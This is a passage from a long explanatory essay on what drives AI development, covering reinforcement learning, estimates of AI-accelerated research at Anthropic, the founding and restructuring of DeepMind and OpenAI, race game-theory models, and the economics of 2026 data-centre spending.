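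Another worry was that companies would run out of text to train on. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there was only one internet. Companies were already spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task such as fixing a program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training strengthens the connections that led to high scores. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the practice environments to video games that the model can replay repeatedly. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so progress in those fields may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

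Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, made a one-off jump on three measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch cannot tell whether heavier reinforcement learning or the use of more computing power when answering was responsible, because both arrived within the same few months.

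The companies had again moved their effort to a new method when the old one became harder to extend. The momentum account predicts this for an industry with expensive data centres and thousands of specialists. The economic account also predicts it, as long as investors expect the new method to be profitable. But outsiders can no longer check investors' calculations as they could in 2020, because scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

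### AI that helps to build AI

Chip companies had to find 18 times as many researchers, but a technology that could do its own research would carry itself forward much more. In 1965, the year of Moore's article, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work, is called recursive self-improvement.

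People often use the term for something much weaker. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Weak recursion is ordinary, as when people use iron tools to make iron. A loop that sped up even when nobody added people or chips would vindicate the momentum account. Cunningham and colleagues call such a speedup self-sustaining acceleration and calculate how strong the loop would have to be to produce it.

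Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one:

- the return to research, meaning how fast training methods improve compared with how fast research effort grows;
- the extra research effort that a more capable AI supplies;
- the extra capability that better training methods produce.

They estimate the first at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 (100 times 0.065) gives the threshold, which is that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared.

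Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient in a year. On these figures, the models gain about 7 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research becomes about three times as productive overall, which is just enough to triple efficiency again the next year with the same staff and chips. If each point makes it only 9% more productive, research becomes not quite twice as productive, and progress slows unless somebody pays for more researchers or computing.

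The 9% is the least certain figure, because it rests on what engineers say about their own productivity. It also appears to be rising. In a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several possible bottlenecks, such as data and computing for experiments, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

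The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. His article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* puts the shortfall at five to ten times, whereas Cunningham's figures imply that less than a doubling would close it. Naam expects diminishing returns at every step, and in September he saw no sign that AI progress as a whole was speeding up. His later article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that many AI agents working in parallel solve problems faster but are little better at solving harder ones. If so, running a million copies of today's models is a poor substitute for having a better model.

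The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in chips, though it is happening much faster in AI. If AI research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it grows 18-fold in under three years, an increase that took chipmakers four decades.

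But Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving major problems in about three years. In both fields, persistence can solve many problems, and a computer can check many of the answers. His comparison fits making programs run efficiently better than it fits choosing what to study, where researchers may need months to discover a bad choice.

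### METR at Anthropic

Most of these estimates use public data, though most of the relevant research happens inside companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic reported in June that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher was getting more than twice as much done. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

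METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the details. On Anthropic's index of capabilities, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

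This is the best evidence so far that the loop is speeding up progress, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, who helped write the 2020 scaling paper and later co-founded Anthropic, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

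Some sceptics, cited in Hyperdimensional, say that Anthropic's gains come from spending on compute that is growing even faster than its models' abilities. This is compatible with METR's finding, because training compute can grow at the same rate as before while a company spends far more on compute to run AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

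A doubled rate of progress also does not show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout, so its record cannot show how fast it would have improved without them. Its two-month delay to pretraining is too short to show this either. A real test would hold staff and computing constant for a year or so to see whether progress slowed, but no company has a commercial reason to try it.

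If the loop sustained itself, an industry could no longer slow down just by hiring fewer people. The loop would still need electricity and chips, which cost money and which a few companies own. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of such systems even if the technical conditions were met. Some of the proposals from 2026 would directly limit the speed of self-improvement.

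Anyone enforcing such a limit would need to know how strong the loop was, and at present the companies decide what outsiders see. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

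## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI: belief and fear of rivals

The momentum account cannot explain why anyone starts a company, because a new one has no plant or specialists to keep busy and no contracts to fill. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, and neither had a product to sell. Several of the founders and early funders believed that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades, and some of them feared it.

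### A party at Peter Thiel's house

Many of these people belonged to a small circle that expected a technological singularity, the point at which I. J. Good's intelligence explosion makes the future impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it would happen in 2045. From 2006, the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit, ran conferences called Singularity Summits with support from Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook.

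Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had designed computer games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience, met Shane Legg at University College London. Legg had written his thesis on *Machine Super Intelligence*. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Hassabis and Legg got onto the programme of the 2010 Summit largely to reach Thiel, who gave a party for the speakers. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked to him about why a bishop and a knight are worth about the same although they move so differently, rather than pitching the company. Thiel invited the founders back to explain their plans, and his firm invested £1.4 million. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype, also invested.

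Hassabis has said he needed a backer with enough money and enough taste for very ambitious projects to fund a company trying to build AGI. Thiel could still hope for a profit, and he made one. But few ordinary investors would have taken the prospect seriously, so only people who believed in AGI were likely to gamble on it. Legg believed in AGI but was not optimistic about it. He told an interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

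Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to Metz, Facebook offered the founders more money personally, but Google agreed to an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google's advertising revenue then paid for the research. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind's running costs in 2016, excluding computing, were about $250 million, in a year when Google's parent company earned about $20 billion. Google could afford this even if DeepMind never earned anything. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the founders had failed, after years of talks, to win more independence, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

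### An answer to Google

Musk opposed the sale. By his account, he also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to digital minds. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and he thought somebody other than Google should do it first if it was going to happen anyway. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, whose researchers would get start-up-style pay if it worked. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies.

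Even if somebody was bound to build AGI eventually, as Altman argued, a second well-funded laboratory could make it arrive sooner and give both laboratories less time to be careful. His argument doesn't account for this effect on timing.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with no duty to make money for anyone. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, so he raised their salaries. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

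In the published emails, no one explains what Hassabis had done to deserve this. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote in 2017 that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but gave no evidence. DeepMind was a real competitor, unlike the German bomb project by 1944. But like the scientists who feared a German bomb, OpenAI's founders acted on what they supposed their rival would do if it succeeded.

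### Heaven and apocalypse

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble gave the belief account a long history, arguing that Western engineering has been a religious project for about a thousand years. He wrote that from the ninth century some Christian thinkers began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced the idea through medieval monks, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the builders of atomic bombs, spacecraft and AI. He meant this literally, and he thought it explained why engineers so often neglect ordinary human needs. But it is hard to show that an idea caused anything across so many centuries, and the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 has no trace of it.

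Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), setting popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both sets of writings describe people trapped in a flawed world and in weak bodies, and promise that a new world is coming soon in which the faithful will have perfect bodies or, in Moravec's case, run as software. Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute, where Moravec had worked, and found that these hopes played little part in most researchers' daily work. He thought they still helped the field by winning it public attention and money.

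The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres name the beliefs more precisely in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their members variously hope that technology will enhance people, spread intelligence through space or secure a vast future population. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its adherents started and funded the race to AGI. The evidence for the funding is fairly strong. Thiel and Tallinn backed DeepMind, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. The link to eugenics is weaker evidence, since it does not show what anyone believes now. The movements also disagree about AI, and some of the strongest advocates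 of halting it are rationalists and effective altruists.

Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, treats belief as something leaders can use. In *Empire of AI* (2025) she compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified it with a civilising mission. She thinks the companies use AGI in the same way, to justify taking other people's data and using cheap labour and large amounts of power and water. She also describes sincere fervour, as when Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful AI at a staff retreat. Altman wrote on his blog in 2013 that the most successful founders set out to create something closer to a religion, and then find that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. It's hard for outsiders to tell whether a founder who thinks this way believes in his own mission.

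None of this shows that the beliefs are wrong. People hoped to fly, often for religious reasons, long before aeroplanes made it possible. Forecasts about AI can also be checked, unlike most prophecies. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming contests, and there should be convincing chatbots. He thought there was a chance of AGI after another few years. By July 2020 none of the three-year forecasts had come true, though most could fairly be called early. Convincing chatbots arrived in 2022, and success in programming contests and on open mathematical problems came in 2025 and 2026, while robotics remains unsolved. On the belief account, work should thin out after failed predictions, but at OpenAI it did not. The company gave up its robotics team and put its effort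 into language models, where progress was quicker than almost anyone had expected.

Many people who build AI hold none of these views. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly over building systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. The proportions are surely different at frontier companies, but plenty of engineers there would do similar work for an advertising firm. Belief explains the motives of the founders and their first backers much better than those of the thousands of people who joined later.

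### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Some researchers want the field to stop treating AGI as its goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement, because people use it to mean different things. They also worry that a field can settle on a goal through incentives or luck, even if the goal has little scientific or social merit. One of their examples is press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition had instead been about outperforming people at work.

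Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set many specific goals, let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them, and spread computing across different approaches. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define AGI better by proposing levels much like those used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's group concedes that this removes some of the problems, but argues that people like AGI because it promises a single grand purpose, so a careful definition will not stop interested parties from using the word to ask for more power and money. That seems right, but the group's own fallback, that the field's overall goal should be to support and benefit human beings, is at least as vague, and OpenAI would say it has had that goal since 2015. The group also addresses its argument to researchers, who no longer decide where most of the money goes.

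If it did persuade funders, it could have sped up development a lot. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to get there "first", which makes sense only if there is one decisive prize rather than a long list of useful programs.

### Why each builds when both would rather not

The rivalry account does not depend on religious belief, or even optimism. Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to build a dangerous kind of AI. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a firm, counting everything it cares about.

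| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A builds** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by building (8 instead of 6). If B builds, A again does better by building (2 instead of 0). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if neither did. No one has to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen. Changing the numbers changes the result:

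| Change | If the other holds back | If the other builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building alone is worth 5, not 8 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Build (2 against 0) | Neither builds, if each trusts the other |
| Being beaten is worth 3, not 0 | Build (8 against 6) | Hold back (3 against 2) | One builds |
| Both changes above | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (3 against 2) | Neither builds |
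| Building together is worth −1, not 2 | Build (8 against 6) | Hold back (0 against −1) | One builds |
| Any firm that builds pays a penalty of 3 | Hold back (6 against 5) | Hold back (0 against −1) | Neither builds |

The penalty works even if the firms don't trust each other, and neither ends up incurring it. Any penalty above 2 is enough if it applies to both firms. If it applies only to A, B builds and A gets 0, which is the standard objection to slowing down alone. Making the race itself more frightening helps less than one might expect, because each firm would still like to be the only one building.

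In 2018 OpenAI wrote a version of the second change into its Charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. If every laboratory made that promise and meant it, each would lose much less by being beaten. But the founders' fear of DeepMind had the opposite effect. If A thinks B's victory would lead to a dictatorship, being beaten is worth perhaps −10 to A instead of 0, and the penalty needed to hold A back rises from just over 2 to just over 12.

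*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how fear of rivals affects the care teams take in building AI. It appeared two years before OpenAI was founded. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a catastrophe. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, for enmity, is how much a team minds losing.

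Take two teams that know each other's skill, and suppose the leader is ahead by a gap g and chooses safety s. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − g and win, which is worth about s − g. It accepts defeat only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − g, which means s ≤ g/e.

So the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), safety is at most 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.4, safety can rise to 0.5, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. In this model, reducing how much rivals fear each other can raise safety as much as a bigger lead.

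Knowing how skilled the teams are can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two teams with full enmity have skills that are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither knows either team's skill, the risk is 50%. If both know everything, it averages about 67%, because teams cut safety most when they can see they are nearly level. This suggests that more openness between laboratories does not always help. The result concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, however, so it is not an argument against inspectors who check whether the rival is taking the precautions it promised.

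The model assumes a single race with one winner, which does not much resemble the crowded field of 2026. It also fixes the number of teams, though adding teams usually increases the danger in it. In reality, people kept founding new teams because they feared rivals. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI to counter Google. Amodei and others left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Hao reports that OpenAI's managers hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Google responded to ChatGPT by merging its two AI laboratories under Hassabis. According to an OpenAI timeline, Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Each founder could claim to be safer than the others, but together they produced the race that Altman's email had taken for granted.

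### From donations to shares

OpenAI also lost its main source of money. By 2017 its researchers had concluded that progress depended on the size of their experiments. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations could not cover that. Musk complained that year that he had supplied 70% of the cash, while people whose names were on the website had given nothing.

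The founders and Musk therefore discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control at the start, and said these would dilute quickly. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they had nearly agreed to it because they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a non-profit. He then pressed for a merger with Tesla, left the board in February 2018 and wrote in December that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

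OpenAI would have shrunk on donations alone, so in March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Altman told Musk that investors understood they should never expect a profit, and the draft announcement said the company would concentrate on research rather than commercial products. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and within a year OpenAI was selling access to its models.

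The most serious test of the non-profit's control came on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned in five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, but many were also loyal to him or thought the board had explained itself badly. The mission legally came first, but the board could not enforce this against the employees and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computers.

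OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025, after months of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The operating company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated purpose against profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it and received a stake of about 26% in it, worth $130 billion at the time according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). The reorganisation also removed the caps on investors' returns.

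Whether the non-profit gained depends on whether the founders were right about how much money AI would make. In 2019 they expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more" than they would owe investors and staff, and nearly all of that surplus would have gone to the non-profit. Under the new terms it owns about a quarter of the company, and will get somewhat more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. That stake is probably worth more than what the non-profit would have received under the caps if AI turns out to be merely a very large business, but if AI becomes what the Charter describes, the non-profit gave up most of an enormous sum. The mission survived as a duty and a shareholding, but OpenAI relaxed or removed it wherever it limited how much money the company could raise.

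### What the diary can prove

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity he had funded, and asked for as much as $134 billion. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury decided unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed those claims, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. So no court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that in August, OpenAI's counterclaims and Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

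The trial's lasting value is in its documents, especially Brockman's private journal. In September 2017, as the talks with Musk were failing, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports his testimony that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered", and that he never made the $100,000 donation he had listed in a fundraising email. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion.

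That November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company, and that if they told Musk they were committed to the non-profit and converted three months later, "it was a lie". The judge said in January 2026 that the notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains longer extracts, in which Brockman also writes that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and the founders consider staying a non-profit if they can raise enough money. These extracts show that Brockman wanted both the money and the mission and was uneasy about the methods, though OpenAI selected them, as Musk's lawyers had selected the earlier ones.

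The journal is still better evidence than the emails, because Brockman was not trying to persuade anybody. Altman sent his May 2015 email to Musk, a rich man who he knew feared Google, so it may reveal more about Musk's fears than his own. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described Altman as someone who would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Others at OpenAI also said different things to different audiences. In January 2016, while OpenAI was publicly promising to share its research, Sutskever privately told his colleagues that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, and that openness was useful meanwhile for recruitment. Brockman wrote in 2018 that the "moral high ground" was their biggest tool. People can sincerely hold a principle while knowing how it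 benefits them, but such remarks make it unwise to treat OpenAI's public statements as a record of its motives.

The pay people gave up is better evidence of their motives than what they said. OpenAI's first recruits were offered $175,000 a year, soon raised to $275,000, plus a small holding of Y Combinator stock. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Andrew Tulloch was earning $800,000 at Facebook and hesitated over the pay cut. In 2025 he refused an enormous package from the same company, by then called Meta, before accepting a job there. People like these could earn far more elsewhere in 2015, so curiosity or belief explains joining OpenAI better than money does. After 2019 the same job came with equity that could be worth many millions, so joining was no longer strong evidence of curiosity or belief.

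Altman's motives are the hardest to judge. He told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, which counts against simple greed but is consistent with ambition, belief or fear of rivals. In their letter of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with him for nearly two years, told him they could not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

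## The AI spending of 2023 to 2026: does expected profit explain it?

In 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are together spending about as much on computers and buildings every twelve hours as Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Expected profit should explain this spending better than it explains other AI development, because these companies answer to shareholders and only an enormous business could repay the money.

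### What four companies are spending

Capital spending is money for things that last for years, in this case mostly chips and the data centres that house them. The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent about $250 billion in the whole of 2024. The Financial Times put the quarterly total at $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The figures probably differ because Fitzgerald includes equipment that Amazon leases. For all of 2026 the companies forecast between $720 billion and $740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion they forecast in January. Some of that spending has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies don't fully separate the two in what they publish.

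Profits from older businesses used to cover all of this spending. In the year to September 2025 the four companies had $209 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending). A year later they had $62 billion, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. The four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Lenders therefore have some influence over the pace of AI development, which they lacked when the companies paid for it from their own profits.

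### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares. It filed the last version before the sale, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American stock-market regulator on 17 November. Auditors must check the annual figures in such a filing, but the quarterly figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI is still privately owned and publishes no accounts.

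| Figure | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $207–210 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2023 | $41 million | Share-sale filing, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Share-sale filing, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Share-sale filing, audited |
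| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Share-sale filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating income, third quarter of 2026 | $2.5 billion | Anthropic's own measure, which leaves out some costs |
| OpenAI's revenue, yearly rate in October 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed source, through Reuters |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports on earlier versions of the filing, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge. Its lenders had the right to take shares instead of repayment. When Anthropic's valuation rose, that right became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it paid no cash.

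Anthropic's operating loss, $1.3 billion over nine months, is a better measure of the business. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss in the third, mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than renting under long contracts. It told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply.

The evidence for the OpenAI figure is much weaker. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed person who told Reuters what OpenAI had told investors, including a forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. A few weeks earlier, Axios, also citing unnamed people, had reported that the rate was already near $70 billion, so someone may have mistaken a forecast for a result.

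Anthropic's stock-market debut raised more than any before it. Investors paid $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The banks that ran the sale could buy a further $12.2 billion of shares, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

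### How much revenue would pay for 2026?

Whether a data centre is worth building depends on the same comparison as the spinning jenny did, its yearly cost against its yearly gain. The sum needs four assumptions:

- The four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, all of it on AI.
- They all divide the money as Alphabet does its spending on computing infrastructure, with 65% going on servers and networking equipment that last about six years. The rest goes on data centres. Alphabet gives these lives of 7 to 40 years, and the sum uses 20.
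- Investors want a return of 10% a year.
- Of each dollar customers pay, 50 cents remains for the hardware and buildings after electricity, staff and everything else.

Repaying a sum P with 10% interest in equal yearly payments over n years takes P × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−n) a year, or about 23 cents per dollar over six years and 12 cents over twenty. The servers therefore cost $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion, $139 billion in all. If half of revenue is available to cover this, customers have to spend $278 billion a year.

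| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $278 billion |
| Only three-quarters of the spending is for AI | $208 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $332 billion |
| Servers last three years | $442 billion |
| Only a quarter of revenue remains for hardware and buildings | $556 billion |
| The last three changes together | $995 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, about two-fifths of the revenue required in the first row. The comparison is rough. It leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, the AI that Google uses to sell advertisements, and every smaller AI company. But OpenAI also rents computers from Oracle, so some of its revenue has to pay for hardware outside the four companies. Adding the four companies' cloud revenue would count some revenue twice, because the laboratories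 are cloud customers.

In the companies' favour, chips take months to install, so those bought in the autumn of 2026 have barely begun to bring in revenue. But $278 billion a year would cover only one year's spending. Bank of America thinks the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which on the same assumptions would need another $443 billion a year. That would bring the revenue needed to about $720 billion a year, six times the two laboratories' present rate. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year, so this is conceivable, though such growth is much easier from a small base.

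Whether the spending turns a profit depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that radio ownership among American households went from 10% to 90% within a decade, but washing machines took several decades to spread as widely. If businesses adopt AI as slowly as households adopted washing machines, most of the chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete before most of the customers arrive, and only the buildings will still be useful.

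Anthropic is less able than the big four to wait for returns. It has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur roughly $448 billion of that before December 2030. That is around $105 billion a year, while its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. The gap helps explain why some critics suspect that slower development would help the laboratories financially.

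### Sixty trillion dollars of wages

Investors who accept these sums usually have a much bigger market in mind than chatbots and programming tools. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize to build training environments in which AI can learn to do whole jobs. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they called the potential market "absurdly large" because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion.

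Tamay Besiroglu told TechCrunch that he had added up all the wages people are paid, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them* traces the American figure to FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The world total of $60 trillion is plausible. The economist Anton Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that labour takes about two-thirds of output. The world produces somewhat over $110 trillion a year, so that share would make the wage bill more than $70 trillion, but labour's share is lower in many poor countries.

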